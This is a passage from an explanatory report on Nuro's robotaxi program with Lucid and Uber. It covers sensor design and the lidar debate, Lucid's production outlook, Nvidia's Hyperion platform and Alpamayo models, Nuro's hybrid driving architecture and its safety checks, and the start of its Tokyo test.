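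Factory fitting should be cheaper than taking apart finished cars to run new cables, and should also make the cars more alike. If a sensor points one degree too far left, the system will place an object 100 metres away about 1.7 metres from its true position, roughly half the width of a lane. Each car still needs calibration to measure such errors, but the corrections are smaller when every bracket sits in nearly the same place.

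### From Nuro's own sensors to bought ones

Nuro used to build some of its own radar and lidar because suitable sensors were hard to buy when it started. Tilo Schwarz told Dickmann that the company has since switched to sensors from large "Tier 1" suppliers, which sell parts directly to carmakers.

Nuro made the switch because of licensing. A company that runs its own delivery robots can use any sensor, but a carmaker may already have a supplier and will want parts it can still replace ten years later. The change also made the hardware easier to build into a normal-looking car. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International noted in its report on the new design that cars covered in large spinning sensors work but are difficult to manufacture at scale.

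Nuro now uses solid-state lidar, which has no large spinning part. Andrew Clare, then Nuro's technology chief, told The Robot Report that the result looked very different from the company's delivery vehicles. A solid-state lidar usually faces one way, so a car needs several to cover the full circle that one spinning unit on the roof could scan.

Nuro still calls the sensor suite "proprietary" on its website. The word probably refers to how Nuro selects and arranges the sensors, since Schwarz said that Nuro buys the sensors themselves. The same page lists solid-state lidars, automotive cameras and imaging radars, which measure height as well as distance and direction.

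None of the three partners appears to have published how many sensors the Gravity carries or who makes them. For comparison, *Waymo Deploys 29 Cameras, 5 Lidars for 'Superhuman' Safety*, a short market summary, lists 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars for Waymo's system and reports that Waymo wants to use fewer.

Changing suppliers creates a problem for the software, because camera models record colours differently and lidar models have different scan patterns. A network trained on one model of camera may learn that camera's quirks instead of what a pedestrian looks like. Schwarz said Nuro trains its perception models on data from the sensor sets it has used over the years, so that the models learn "the scene, not the sensor artifacts".

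### How speed and surroundings set the requirements

Schwarz said the sensors a car needs depend on its speed and surroundings. High speeds require long range, and streets full of pedestrians and cyclists require good coverage close to the car, often from more than one type of sensor.

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the hard braking and 100-millisecond delay used earlier, the Gravity needs about 36 metres to stop from 45 mph but 85 metres from 70 mph, the limit for its highway tests with a safety operator. The sensors must also recognise an obstacle at that distance, which requires fine resolution as well as range. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between them is 6 centimetres at 36 metres and 15 centimetres at 85 metres. A 20-centimetre-high tyre on the road would reflect three or four rows of points at 36 metres, but only one or two at 85 metres.

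Roof sensors have blind spots close to the car. Suppose a roof sensor sits 1.8 metres above the ground and its lowest beam points 25 degrees below horizontal. The beam would pass over the head of a 90-centimetre-tall child standing within 1.9 metres of the sensor. A longer-range sensor in the same place would not help, so the Gravity also has sensors in its body.

Before building anything, Nuro's engineers model the vehicle's shape in simulation, check which areas each sensor covers, and look for the smallest set of sensors that covers the situations in the operational design domain. To save money, they first consider removing or moving individual sensors, and only then consider dropping a whole sensor type.

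### Could cameras do it alone?

Nuro combines cameras, radar and lidar because each type of sensor fails in different conditions. Low sun can blind a camera but has little effect on radar. For nearly two decades, most engineers agreed that a self-driving car needed several types of sensor, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla broke with that view in 2016, when it set out to achieve self-driving with cameras and computing power.

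According to Contrary Research (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that lidar and radar are too expensive, harder to scale and unnecessary for safety. The argument is that people drive mainly by sight, so camera images must contain enough information, and AI must solve the rest. Tesla can also put cheap cameras on every car it sells and learn from all of them. This is the strongest point, because driving systems most need to learn rare situations, and a fleet of millions encounters far more of them than a fleet of a hundred.

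By November 2026 Tesla had also shown that a car can drive itself without lidar, since Kothari counted it among the few companies offering paid rides in the United States with nobody at the wheel. The argument is now about how safe such a car is compared with one that has more sensors.

The best argument for lidar is that it measures distance directly, whatever the object is. With cameras, software has to estimate distance from what it learned in training, and it can produce a wrong estimate with high confidence when an object was not in its training data, such as an overturned trailer. A driver supervising the car might catch the mistake, but a driverless car can only catch it with its other sensors.

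The cost of extra sensors is also a weaker objection for taxis than for private cars. If the sensors add a hypothetical $10,000 to a taxi that drives 300,000 miles over its life, they cost about 3 cents a mile. A private buyer has to pay the whole $10,000 up front for a car that may be driven less than half as far. Nuro also wants to sell to private owners, so it will still have to address the cost.

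Schwarz expects lidar to get cheaper, which could let Nuro add more units. He also expects imaging radar to improve, and it could come close to lidar's resolution while still measuring speed directly. He called the race between the two "open" and said a larger fleet would show which sensors contribute most in dangerous situations.

Nuro is right to keep the lidar because its fleet is still too small to show that removing it would be safe. To be 95% confident that removing lidar causes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a mistake. A hundred test cars each driving 60,000 miles a year would take five years to cover that distance. A million private cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would take less than a day, but their maker would still have to work out from the recordings which mistakes human drivers had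 corrected.

Comparing Tesla's crash rate with its rivals' will not settle the matter either. The safety researcher Koopman pointed out in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar* that the two camps also differ in fleet size, in whether they limit their cars to mapped areas, and in how much they rely on end-to-end learning. If one camp turns out to be safer, any of these could be the reason.

### Production up to December 2026

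Lucid delivered the first Gravity for the test fleet in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported in October that people were still driving the cars manually and that the fleet would grow to more than 100. Lucid had supplied 75 engineering vehicles when Electrek reported on Nuro's driverless test permit in 2026. In November, Kothari reported that the fleet had more than 100 cars and that those in the driverless tests had newer hardware and software than those in the earlier phase.

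These are test vehicles. At CES, the partners expected to start building the production robotaxi in Arizona later in 2026, after final validation. In late November, AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) still listed fleet production as a future step, between employee rides and the public launch. As of early December, none of the partners appears to have announced that production has begun.

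Lucid could build Uber's 10,000 Gravitys even with its factory on reduced shifts, since the order comes to about 420 vehicles a quarter over six years. Dnistran (2026), in *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*, reported that Lucid built 2,954 vehicles in the third quarter, 38% fewer than in the second, after it cut one of the factory's two shifts in June. Lucid could also use the business. It built roughly 13,200 vehicles in the first nine months of 2026, after forecasting in April at least 25,000 for the year.

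The mid-size robotaxi is much less certain. Lambert (2026) noted in September, in *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe*, that Lucid had just delayed the underlying car when it announced its deal with Bolt, which relies on the same platform. Lucid now plans to launch the ordinary version in the second half of 2027. The late-2028 target for Uber's version dates from before the delay.

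Lucid also has to stay in business until then. In November, Lucid (2026) announced that it had used 30% less cash than in the previous quarter and added $1.75 billion in liquidity, the money it holds or can borrow. The increase came from a larger loan facility with the Saudi fund and should last into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). That is about a year before Lucid planned to start building the mid-size robotaxi, so Uber's largest order depends on Lucid first raising more money or selling many more cars.

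## 2025 to 2026: Nvidia's role in Uber's robotaxi plans

Uber's robotaxi plans extend beyond Lucid. On 28 October 2025, three months after the Lucid and Nuro deal, Uber and Nvidia announced a plan to put 100,000 self-driving vehicles on Uber's app. At the time, Uber expected its fleet with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta to grow only to "hundreds" of cars, according to TTNews' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis*.

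The companies expected the first cars with Nvidia's new hardware in 2027 but did not say when the fleet would reach 100,000, according to newmobility.news' *Uber targets 100,000 robotaxis in partnership with Nvidia, Foxconn* (2025). Nvidia wrote only that it "can support" Uber in reaching that number "over time", as quoted in The Robot Report's *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027* (2025). That statement is a safer guide than the one Nvidia vice president Kari Briski made at a press briefing, where she promised more than 100,000 robotaxis worldwide within a few years, according to GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream*.

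In January 2025, Uber agreed to share some of its driving data with Nvidia. Uber later agreed to collect more than three million hours of driving data for robotaxis, and Nvidia agreed to supply the processors, AI models and software to sort the data, search it and turn it into simulations. The companies call this a "robotaxi data factory". A thousand cars each recording ten hours a day would take 300 days to collect three million hours.

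The carmaker Stellantis was to supply at least 5,000 of the vehicles. Stellantis would build the cars, Nvidia would provide the driving software, and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn would help integrate the hardware. Uber would run the service and provide remote assistance, which Nuro's staff do in the Gravity tests. But Stellantis (2025) described the agreement as a non-binding memorandum, with production targeted for 2028. Uber's later contract for Lucid's mid-size cars is a much firmer commitment, though it has conditions.

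### How the Lucid order fits in

Uber's target of 100,000 vehicles under the Nvidia plan includes the 20,000 Lucid Gravitys it ordered in July, TTNews reported, so adding the two numbers counts the Gravitys twice. The Lucid order came before the Nvidia plan, so the plan did not lead to it. SiliconANGLE's *Uber to deploy 20,000 autonomous taxis in partnership with Lucid and Nuro* (2025) had already reported in July that the Nuro Driver would run on Thor.

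With the Stellantis cars, announced orders came to 25,000, a quarter of the target. Uber has since raised the Lucid order to 35,000 and backed Waabi's plan for 25,000 robotaxis, which will also use Thor. If all of these count toward the target, the total is 65,000. Uber and Nvidia do not appear to have published a breakdown, and many of these vehicles depend on milestones or on cars that are not yet in production.

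Some coverage has confused the plans. In May 2026, Engadget reported that all 100,000 vehicles would be in the United States, although Briski had described a worldwide fleet. The plans had also become easier to confuse in March 2026, when a further announcement covered robotaxis that Nvidia's own software will drive. Those cars are separate from the Gravitys, which Nuro's software drives.

### What the Gravity takes from Hyperion

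Carmakers can follow Hyperion, Nvidia's reference design, closely or change parts of it. The current version, Hyperion 10, had two Thor computers, 14 cameras, nine radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and one lidar when Nvidia introduced it in October 2025. By September 2026, Nvidia listed it with three lidars.

The Gravity uses only part of this design. Nvidia describes the Nuro Driver as Nuro's software and sensors paired with Nvidia's computing and networking hardware.

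| Part of Hyperion | Does the Gravity robotaxi use it? |
|---|---|
| Thor computer | Yes, though the number per car is not public |
| DriveOS | Yes, according to Nvidia's description of the Nuro Driver |
| Networking hardware | Yes, according to the same description |
| Circuit board design | Probably not, since Nuro lists its own computing modules |
| Sensor set | No, Nuro chooses and arranges its own |
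| DRIVE AV driving software | No, Nuro writes its own |

In 2025, Nvidia presented its Hyperion design as hardware that could run any compatible driving software. In June 2026, it included its own DRIVE AV software in the description (Nvidia, 2026). A robotaxi "built on Hyperion" may therefore run Nvidia's driving software or another company's.

### Nvidia's tools for training and simulation

Nvidia sells the computer in Uber's robotaxi, sells tools for training and testing driving software, and owns shares in Nuro from the August 2025 funding round. These roles can help Nuro, but Nvidia also develops its own driving software, which makes it a competitor.

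Nvidia's tools are for the work developers do before software reaches a car. Developers can train models on Nvidia's DGX computers and test them in simulation. A program called NuRec rebuilds a recorded street scene in three dimensions from sensor data, and a group of models called Cosmos can alter the scene. From one recording of a left turn, engineers could make versions at night, in rain, or with a motorcycle behind a van.

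If a developer starts with 5,000 recordings and varies each with five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and ten kinds of behaviour by other drivers, it has 5,000 × 5 × 4 × 10, or one million scenes. These are less useful than a million separate encounters on the road, because they all come from the same 5,000 places and omit any danger that appears in neither the recordings nor the list of variations.

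Nvidia's September overview lists only the Thor computer for the Lucid, Nuro and Uber programme, so it is unclear how much Nuro uses these tools. It is also unclear whether Nuro will get access to the three million hours of data. If Uber gives the recordings to Nvidia but not to its other suppliers, the data factory could help one of Nuro's competitors catch up.

### Alpamayo and Nvidia's own driving software

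Alpamayo is a family of AI models that Nvidia develops for driving systems such as its own DRIVE AV and releases for others to use. Alpamayo 1.5, from March 2026, takes in camera video, the car's recent motion, directions and written instructions. According to Nvidia (2026), the model produces a path and a written explanation of the reasoning behind it.

The reasoning is supposed to help in unusual situations, such as a construction zone where the lane markings conflict with the cones. Nvidia reports that adding examples of reasoning and high-level decisions to a model's training cut the average error in its predicted path by 43% on a difficult test, from 2.08 to 1.18. That is a large gain, but the test was open-loop, meaning the model's predictions did not control the vehicle.

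Later in 2026 Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super, the model with 34 billion parameters. Developers can use it as a "teacher" and train a smaller model from it to run on Thor. Nvidia published these results alongside those of an earlier model, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano:

| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | Alpamayo 2 Super | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted path over 6.4 seconds | 0.916 m | 0.911 m | Lower |
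| Reasoning about driving scenes | 0.414 | 0.433 | Higher |
| Driving in simulation | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 | Higher |

The path error improved by only five millimetres. The measure also understates the error a car could make, because the model proposes six paths and only the one closest to the real path is scored, while a car must choose one. In simulation, the new model did better, but the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 on the reasoning test, higher than either model. These results support using Alpamayo 2 Super to train and check other models, but they do not show that a car could safely drive with it alone.

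Alpamayo may be more valuable as a source of labels. Nvidia says the model can explain why a car in a recorded clip slowed or changed lanes and mark the objects responsible, cutting labelling work from months to days. Its licence lets companies modify the model and sell products based on it without asking Nvidia. Nuro could therefore label its own recordings with Alpamayo while still writing its own driving software, but it does not appear to have announced doing so. A carmaker could also build on the same free model and decide it does not need to license the Nuro Driver.

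### Will Nvidia compete with Nuro on Uber?

In March 2026, Uber and Nvidia announced a robotaxi fleet that Nvidia's software alone will drive (*NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities*). It is due to start in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities on four continents by 2028. Nuro's public service is due in the Bay Area in the first quarter of 2027. If Nvidia keeps to its schedule, the two systems could be competing for the same passengers within months of Nuro's launch.

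In each city, Nvidia and Uber plan to collect data with the cars first, then launch with an operator, and later remove the operator. They did not specify which stage they expect to reach in the first half of 2027, so any cars carrying passengers by then may still have someone in the driver's seat.

Based on public evidence, Nuro is further along than Nvidia, since its Gravity tests are already driverless. Nvidia's September overview still described the 28-city rollout as a plan and gave no test mileage for the cars its software will drive there.

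The schedule is also very fast. Going from two cities in mid-2027 to 28 by the end of 2028 would mean adding one about every three weeks, and each city has to go through three stages. Nvidia's March release includes a disclaimer that its statements about future products are not a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". The disclaimer is routine, but it is a reason to treat the 28 cities as an ambition.

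Uber and Nvidia did not name the car for the first two cities. The Mercedes-Benz S-Class is a more likely candidate than a Stellantis vehicle, because Stellantis does not plan to start production until 2028. Nvidia lists the S-Class as the basis of a robotaxi project with Uber that uses DRIVE AV. Stellantis may not rely on Nvidia's software. Its 2025 memorandum named DRIVE AV, but by September 2026 Nvidia was also listing a Stellantis project with Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software. Nvidia would still sell the computer for the Wayve project.

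Nvidia has already won an order of the kind Nuro needs. Lucid and Bolt had not chosen the driving software when they announced their European deal in September 2026. A month later, Bolt picked Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack, which combines the reasoning models with conventional perception and planning, for at least 25,000 vehicles. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the work will start in Madrid in 2027 with cars that collect data and carry no passengers, and that even this stage needs regulatory approval. Whether Nuro bid for the work is not public.

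Lucid also plans to use Nvidia's driving software in cars for private buyers, another market Nuro wants to enter. Lucid will gain experience with both companies' systems. Nuro's position in the Gravity is fairly secure because Uber has licensed its system for that car, and replacing it would mean repeating much of the integration and safety work. Competition from Nvidia will matter more when Uber or another customer chooses software for the next car or city.

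### Uber's other robotaxi partners

Most of the developers Uber works with use Nvidia hardware in the car, but the main exceptions already carry passengers. The table draws on the products listed in Nvidia's September overview, Uber's announcements, and reporting by TTNews and Smart Cities Dive on Uber's American services in 2026.

| Developer | Nvidia hardware in the car | Service or plan with Uber |
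|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Thor | Bay Area, public rides planned for early 2027 |
| Waabi | Thor | Plan for 25,000 robotaxis |
| Autobrains | Hyperion | Munich, planned for late 2026 |
| Wayve | Hyperion, in a Nissan prototype | Tokyo pilot, planned for late 2026 |
| Zoox | DRIVE computer | Las Vegas, planned for summer 2026, then Los Angeles |
| WeRide | Thor, in its GXR robotaxi | Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, running |
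| Avride | A partner, but Nvidia names no product | Dallas, running |
| Motional | None named | Las Vegas, running |
| Waymo | Not on Nvidia's list | Austin and Atlanta, running |

Pony.ai, Momenta and May Mobility, which have agreements with Uber, also develop their systems on Nvidia's in-vehicle computers. Nvidia does not list Waymo, though it would have good reason to name such a prominent customer. The omission does not prove that Waymo's cars contain no Nvidia parts. Nvidia says only that it will "explore" working more closely with Motional.

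Nvidia also claims that every major commercial robotaxi programme runs on its technology, but it includes companies that use Nvidia only for training or simulation. Tesla, for example, counts because it trains its networks on Nvidia supercomputers.

Most of Uber's dependence on Nvidia is therefore still to come. The table lists no Nvidia computer for any of the three developers in Uber's American services in Austin, Atlanta, Dallas and Las Vegas. The large orders for later years, from Lucid and Waabi, both use Thor.

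Progress on the planned services is hard to confirm. In June 2026 Nvidia announced that Uber and Autobrains, an Israeli software company, would launch in Munich later that year, with a carmaker still to be named. In September Nvidia still described the programme as in development.

### The case for a common platform

ABI Research's *Ride-Hailing Companies Need Autonomous Driving Platforms* argues for Uber's approach in its title. Uber works with more than a dozen developers and several carmakers, and without a common design, each pairing of driving system and car model needs its own engineering. For example, five driving systems and six car models make 30 pairings. If they all used the same computer, sensors and connections, carmakers would fit the design once to each model and developers would adapt each driving system once, for a total of 11 jobs instead of 30.

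Each pairing would still need testing, because cars differ in how they brake and where their sensors sit, but some evidence could carry over. If Nvidia has shown that Thor detects a memory fault and reports it in time, a developer does not have to prove it again from scratch. Nvidia also argues that cars with the same hardware can learn from each other faster, which is plausible because their recordings would look much alike.

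Nuro gets only part of this benefit. It shares the computer and operating system with other developers but uses its own sensors, so recordings from a standard Hyperion car would not match Nuro's. The standard has also changed from one lidar to three, and a developer that had trained its software for the first version would have had to adapt it within a year.

Nuro was also among the first members of Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks products for safety and cybersecurity. The lab has outside accreditation, and Nvidia calls its evaluations independent. But Nvidia sells the platform that many members use, so a favourable result from the lab deserves less weight than one from a body with no stake in sales.

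The simplest argument is that the cost of preparing a computer and its safety evidence, like Nuro's engineering costs, is much smaller per car when spread across 100,000 cars. Few robotaxi companies could easily reach that volume alone.

### What Uber and Nuro risk by sharing a supplier

If 100,000 robotaxis each had two Thor computers, Uber's partners would need 200,000, all from Nvidia. A shortage could delay several robotaxi services at once. A design fault or a bad software update could be worse, because regulators might order every affected car off the road on the same day, whichever company made its driving software.

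A problem with Nvidia's system that stopped Nuro's robotaxis would hurt Uber less than Nuro. Uber would still have its millions of human drivers and couriers, and Waymo's and Motional's cars might be able to keep running. Nuro would have no robotaxi service until Nvidia fixed the problem. A second chip supplier would therefore help Nuro more than Uber, but Nuro, which has far less money, would have to do most of the work of moving its software.

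The price of Nvidia's software is a bigger risk to Nuro than a higher chip price. If Nvidia charged $1,000 more per car and the car drove 300,000 miles over its life, the increase would add about a third of a cent per mile. But Nvidia earns money on the computer regardless of who writes the software, so it could offer the two together for less than Nuro needs to charge for a licence. It could also design future chips around its own models first.

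Nvidia has reasons not to favour its own software too heavily. It owns part of Nuro, and it sells computers to Waabi, Wayve and other developers that would look for another supplier if they thought they were being disadvantaged. In June 2026 Nvidia called itself the only company offering a Level 4-ready platform to the whole industry. If that is true, those developers have few alternatives, and their threat to leave is weak. Nvidia will have to treat its customers more carefully if rival platforms become good enough.

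Uber stands to gain the most from a common platform. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wants a "multi-player" market, and Sriram of Reuters described the Nvidia deal as part of Uber's strategy of assembling partners instead of building the technology itself. The more easily Uber can run different driving software on the same hardware, the more bargaining power it has over each developer, including Nuro. It would not gain the same power over its main hardware supplier, Nvidia, which would still sell the computer in each car.

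## 2025 to 2026: One driving model for many vehicles and cities

The easier it becomes for Uber to switch between suppliers of driving software, the more Nuro needs a system it can move quickly to a new car or city. Nuro's July 2025 deal with Uber and Lucid called for launches in dozens of markets over six years. Even two dozen markets would require a launch every three months on average, and Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters that collecting local data and tuning a driving system to a new market can take several months.

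On 21 April 2026 Nuro presented its "Universal Autonomy Model". Nuro markets its driving software and developer tools as the "Universal Autonomy Platform" and advertises that its AI models let it add sensors and enter new places "without having to reengineer the system".

### What goes in and what comes out

Nuro's product pages and Tilo Schwarz's interview with Dickmann describe the main parts of the system, with some gaps.

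| | What Nuro describes | What these descriptions do not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera, radar and lidar data, combined early, plus "low-cost map priors" | How detailed the stored map is |
| Picture of the scene | Objects with classes and tracks, road signs, crosswalks, lane restrictions, right-of-way | How much of this the planner uses |
| Driving output | "Human-like driving decisions" with reasoning in words | Whether a decision is a full path or a choice such as "yield", and whether the words influence it |
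| Training | Recordings from several generations of Nuro's sensors | The model's size, the amount of data and the order of the training stages |

The driving decisions come from what Nuro calls a "behavior world model", a network that predicts how a scene will develop, including how other people will react to the car. At a four-way stop, another driver may wait if the Gravity edges forward but go first if it hesitates. To represent that difference, a model must consider the car's own next move when it predicts everyone else's path.

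The Universal Autonomy Model probably consists of more than one network, despite its name. In its product description, Nuro refers to "AI foundation models" in the plural and lists a separate one for mapping. In an undated job advertisement, Nuro describes the team as "moving towards a more end-to-end" system, which suggests that it was still joining the parts together at the time. Judging from Nuro's earlier research, the training stages probably resemble those of CIMRL, the 2024 method of training first on human driving and then by trial and error in simulation.

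### Separate modules, one network, or a mix

In a system of separate modules, the planner receives only a list of objects from the perception module. The list might describe a woman standing at the kerb as a stationary pedestrian 14 metres away. The camera images also show that she has one foot in the road and is looking at her phone, but the planner doesn't receive these details unless an engineer designed the list to include them.

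Each module is also trained to improve its own score. A half-metre error in an object's position hardly matters for a parked car 50 metres ahead but matters a great deal for a cyclist beside the door. The two errors might count equally in an ordinary detection score.

An end-to-end model avoids both problems. Its early layers pass on embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned during training, so the phone can affect the path even if no one has defined a category for it. Training uses the error in the final path to adjust every layer, and the network learns which details of an image matter for driving.

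Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, has promoted this approach as "AV 2.0". He said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve's 2017 pitch was to replace hand-engineered perception, mapping, planning and control with one network. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that a company using end-to-end learning also needs fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect the modules. He called it "another bite at the apple" for companies that fell behind with the older approach.

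Waymo disagrees. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He said that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't retry after a mistake. Waymo has more relevant experience than anyone else, with over 200 million driverless miles. But Axios pointed out that a standard that rewards years of testing also protects Waymo's lead.

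Nuro's position is close to Waymo's. One of its founders called AV 2.0 a "myth" in the subtitle of *The Architecture Debate* (Zhu, 2026). Schwarz prefers a hybrid, which can learn a police officer's gestures from examples but still outputs objects and tracks that engineers can measure.

Nuro can test its system with far less driving if it can read the list of detected objects, not just the car's path. Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the system misses a pedestrian in rain less than once in 10,000 encounters. With the list, it needs about 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss. If it can only see the path, it needs about three million encounters to show the same thing, assuming one miss in a hundred leads to a visibly dangerous path.

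If the planner in a hybrid system works from embeddings and the list of objects is a separate output, the list can be right while the planned path is wrong. For example, the list may include a pedestrian even though the path runs too close to her. Good perception scores are therefore weaker evidence that the car will drive safely than they would be in a modular system, where the planner has only the list to work from. A hybrid also needs a check that compares the planned path with the listed objects before the car moves.

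### What the safety checks can catch

In May 2026, Nuro co-founder Dave Ferguson told Hawkins (2026), in *Why Nuro thinks being a robotaxi ‘second mover’ gives it an advantage*, that Nuro pairs its end-to-end models with lessons from its older, more rules-based systems. He called this "sanity checking" that the car does not get too close to pedestrians or other vehicles or break traffic rules.

In a simple version, the model could propose a path for the next four seconds. For each tenth of a second, the check calculates the distance between the car's outline and each pedestrian's predicted position. If any distance is below a limit, say one metre, the check rejects the path and the system tries another or brakes. Engineers can verify short code like this far more thoroughly than a neural network. Nuro has not said that its checks take this form.

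However, the check can only protect pedestrians that perception has found. It may also reject safe paths. If the system proposes ten paths a second and the check wrongly rejects one in a million, each car will have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would have about 360 false alarms a day, and if each one made the car brake hard, passengers and following drivers would soon notice. Loosening the limit reduces false alarms but lets more bad paths through.

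If a police officer waves the Gravity through a red light, the learned model may interpret the gesture correctly, but a rule against crossing on red would still stop the car. The rule check therefore needs an exception for people directing traffic, and it has to rely on a neural network to recognise them. Alternatively, the car can stop and ask remote assistance, which is safe in most places but slow when a queue is building behind it.

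The second driving program that Nuro mentioned at its licensing launch sits behind these checks. Nuro describes it only as a "backup parallel autonomy stack". Its protection depends on what the two systems share. If the main system made a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles and a fully independent backup caught 99% of them, one would get through every 10 million miles. But if half of the mistakes came from perception that both systems used, the backup would miss that half, and one would get through about every 200,000 miles.

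That is a fiftyfold difference, and Nuro's one-line description does not show which case is closer to the truth. Nuro's older, more rules-based software would be a natural choice for the backup because it would probably make different mistakes from a newer learned model. Ferguson's remarks are consistent with Nuro using it this way but do not confirm it.

### How Waymo combines the two approaches

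Waymo published a much fuller description of its own hybrid in December 2025, in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The fast part of its foundation model combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects and embeddings for quick reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model, which works with both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini to handle scenes that call for general knowledge. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, a car relying on geometry alone could drive past. The slow part can signal the car to turn around or take another route.

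Both parts feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and proposes paths. Training errors flow back through the whole model, as in a pure end-to-end system, but the model also outputs objects and road features in readable form. A separate layer on the car checks each path before the car follows it.

Waymo also reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is evidence that a hybrid can work at scale, but it doesn't show that the architecture is the reason, because Waymo's sensors, maps and choice of roads also contribute to the result.

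The design has not prevented serious mistakes either. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reported in November that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. Nuro should not assume that using the same kind of architecture makes its system safe in work zones.

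Nuro also has much less driving experience to learn from. Its company page lists over two million autonomous miles, about a hundredth of Waymo's total. A general model could close part of that gap by learning more from each mile, but it cannot learn from rare events that its cars have never encountered and its simulator has never produced.

### A recent end-to-end result

For comparison, the Autoware Foundation Robotaxi Working Group's *AutoE2E* (2026) is an open-source model that uses neither language nor a separate list of objects. It takes images from six cameras at eight moments, a detailed map, the planned route and 6.4 seconds of the car's motion. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends) for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

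Simple arithmetic turns those numbers into a path. In each 0.1-second step, the speed v changes by 0.1 × a, where a is the acceleration, and the heading changes by 0.1 × v × κ, where κ is the curvature. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a curvature of 0.05 (a circle with a 20-metre radius) turns by 0.05 radians per step, or just under three degrees, so a right-angle turn takes a little over three seconds.

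On recorded drives, the model's path was on average 0.745 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, and 2.02 metres away at the end. These figures treat errors in every direction the same, though some are more dangerous than others. Misjudging the driver's acceleration by 0.45 metres per second squared, a light touch on the pedal, is enough to put the car two metres too far forward after three seconds. That is harmless on an empty road, but an error of two metres to the side would put the car partly in the next lane.

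The test was also easier than real driving in one respect, because the working group derived the route from the lanes the human driver later used. The model's input therefore contained part of the answer, and *AutoE2E* acknowledges that the test cannot show that the route input improves accuracy. The test was open-loop, and the model has not yet been validated driving under its own control.

AutoE2E has 79.9 million parameters, while many newer driving models have billions, and it runs at up to 76 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. It is not end-to-end in the strict sense, because the working group trained only 1.45 million of its parameters, under 2%, and took nearly all the rest from an existing camera model that it left unchanged. The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely, and Nuro's hybrid may differ less from the systems its competitors sell under that name than it appears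 from the debate.

*AutoE2E* also argues that a system's written reasons help engineers inspect it only if someone has shown that they match what the car did, and that most research on such systems assumes this instead of testing it. The same doubt applies to Nuro's "natural language reasoning", as it did to LAMBDA, the company's 2024 commentary system.

### Moving the software to another vehicle

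Acceleration and curvature describe the motion of almost any road vehicle, so a driving model does not have to be specific to one car. Schwarz compared this to a human driver, who uses the same skills in different cars and adapts quickly to a new one. Nuro separates its general driving software from a thin layer that exchanges a small set of commands and status signals with the particular vehicle.

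For steering, for example, the model can output the same curve for every vehicle, and the layer converts it into the wheel angle each vehicle needs. To follow a circle of radius R, a vehicle whose axles are a distance L apart must turn its front wheels by an angle δ, where tan δ = L ÷ R. For a circle with a 12-metre radius, a car with axles 3 metres apart needs 14 degrees, a delivery robot with axles 2 metres apart needs about 9.5, and a van with axles 4.5 metres apart needs nearly 21.

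But some differences between vehicles affect the planning as well as the layer. In that turn, the car's rear wheels run about 0.4 metres inside the path of its front wheels, while the van's run about 0.8 metres inside, enough to clip a kerb that the car would clear. The planner therefore needs data on the vehicle's shape. It also needs data on how quickly the brakes respond, because an extra 0.2-second delay adds 4 metres to the stopping distance at 45 mph. The cameras also sit higher on a van than on a car, so the perception model receives a different view of the same cyclist.

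Schwarz said Nuro had brought up two new vehicle platforms from scratch in the past year and reached autonomous driving in "a relatively short time". He said Nuro had learned from its delivery robots, whose software was harder to reuse because it was tightly integrated with the vehicle.

Autonomous driving with a safety operator is a much smaller achievement than autonomous driving without one. Lucid delivered the first Gravity for the test fleet in September 2025, and driverless testing began 14 months later, in November 2026. In 2024, Nuro already had permission for driverless delivery robots in three of the four cities used for those tests. The 14 months also covered a new computer, new sensors and permit applications, so the vehicle layer may account for little of the delay. Still, the time to driverless operation matters most to a carmaker considering a licence, and so far it has been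 over a year, even on familiar streets.

### The Tokyo test

On 11 March 2026, Nuro reported in *One Model, All Roads* that its cars were driving themselves on public roads in Tokyo, although it had not trained the system on any Japanese driving data. Nuro called this "zero-shot" autonomy, using the machine-learning term for doing a task without having trained on examples of it. Japan was a demanding choice because traffic keeps to the left, the streets are dense, and signs, signals and lane markings differ from American ones.

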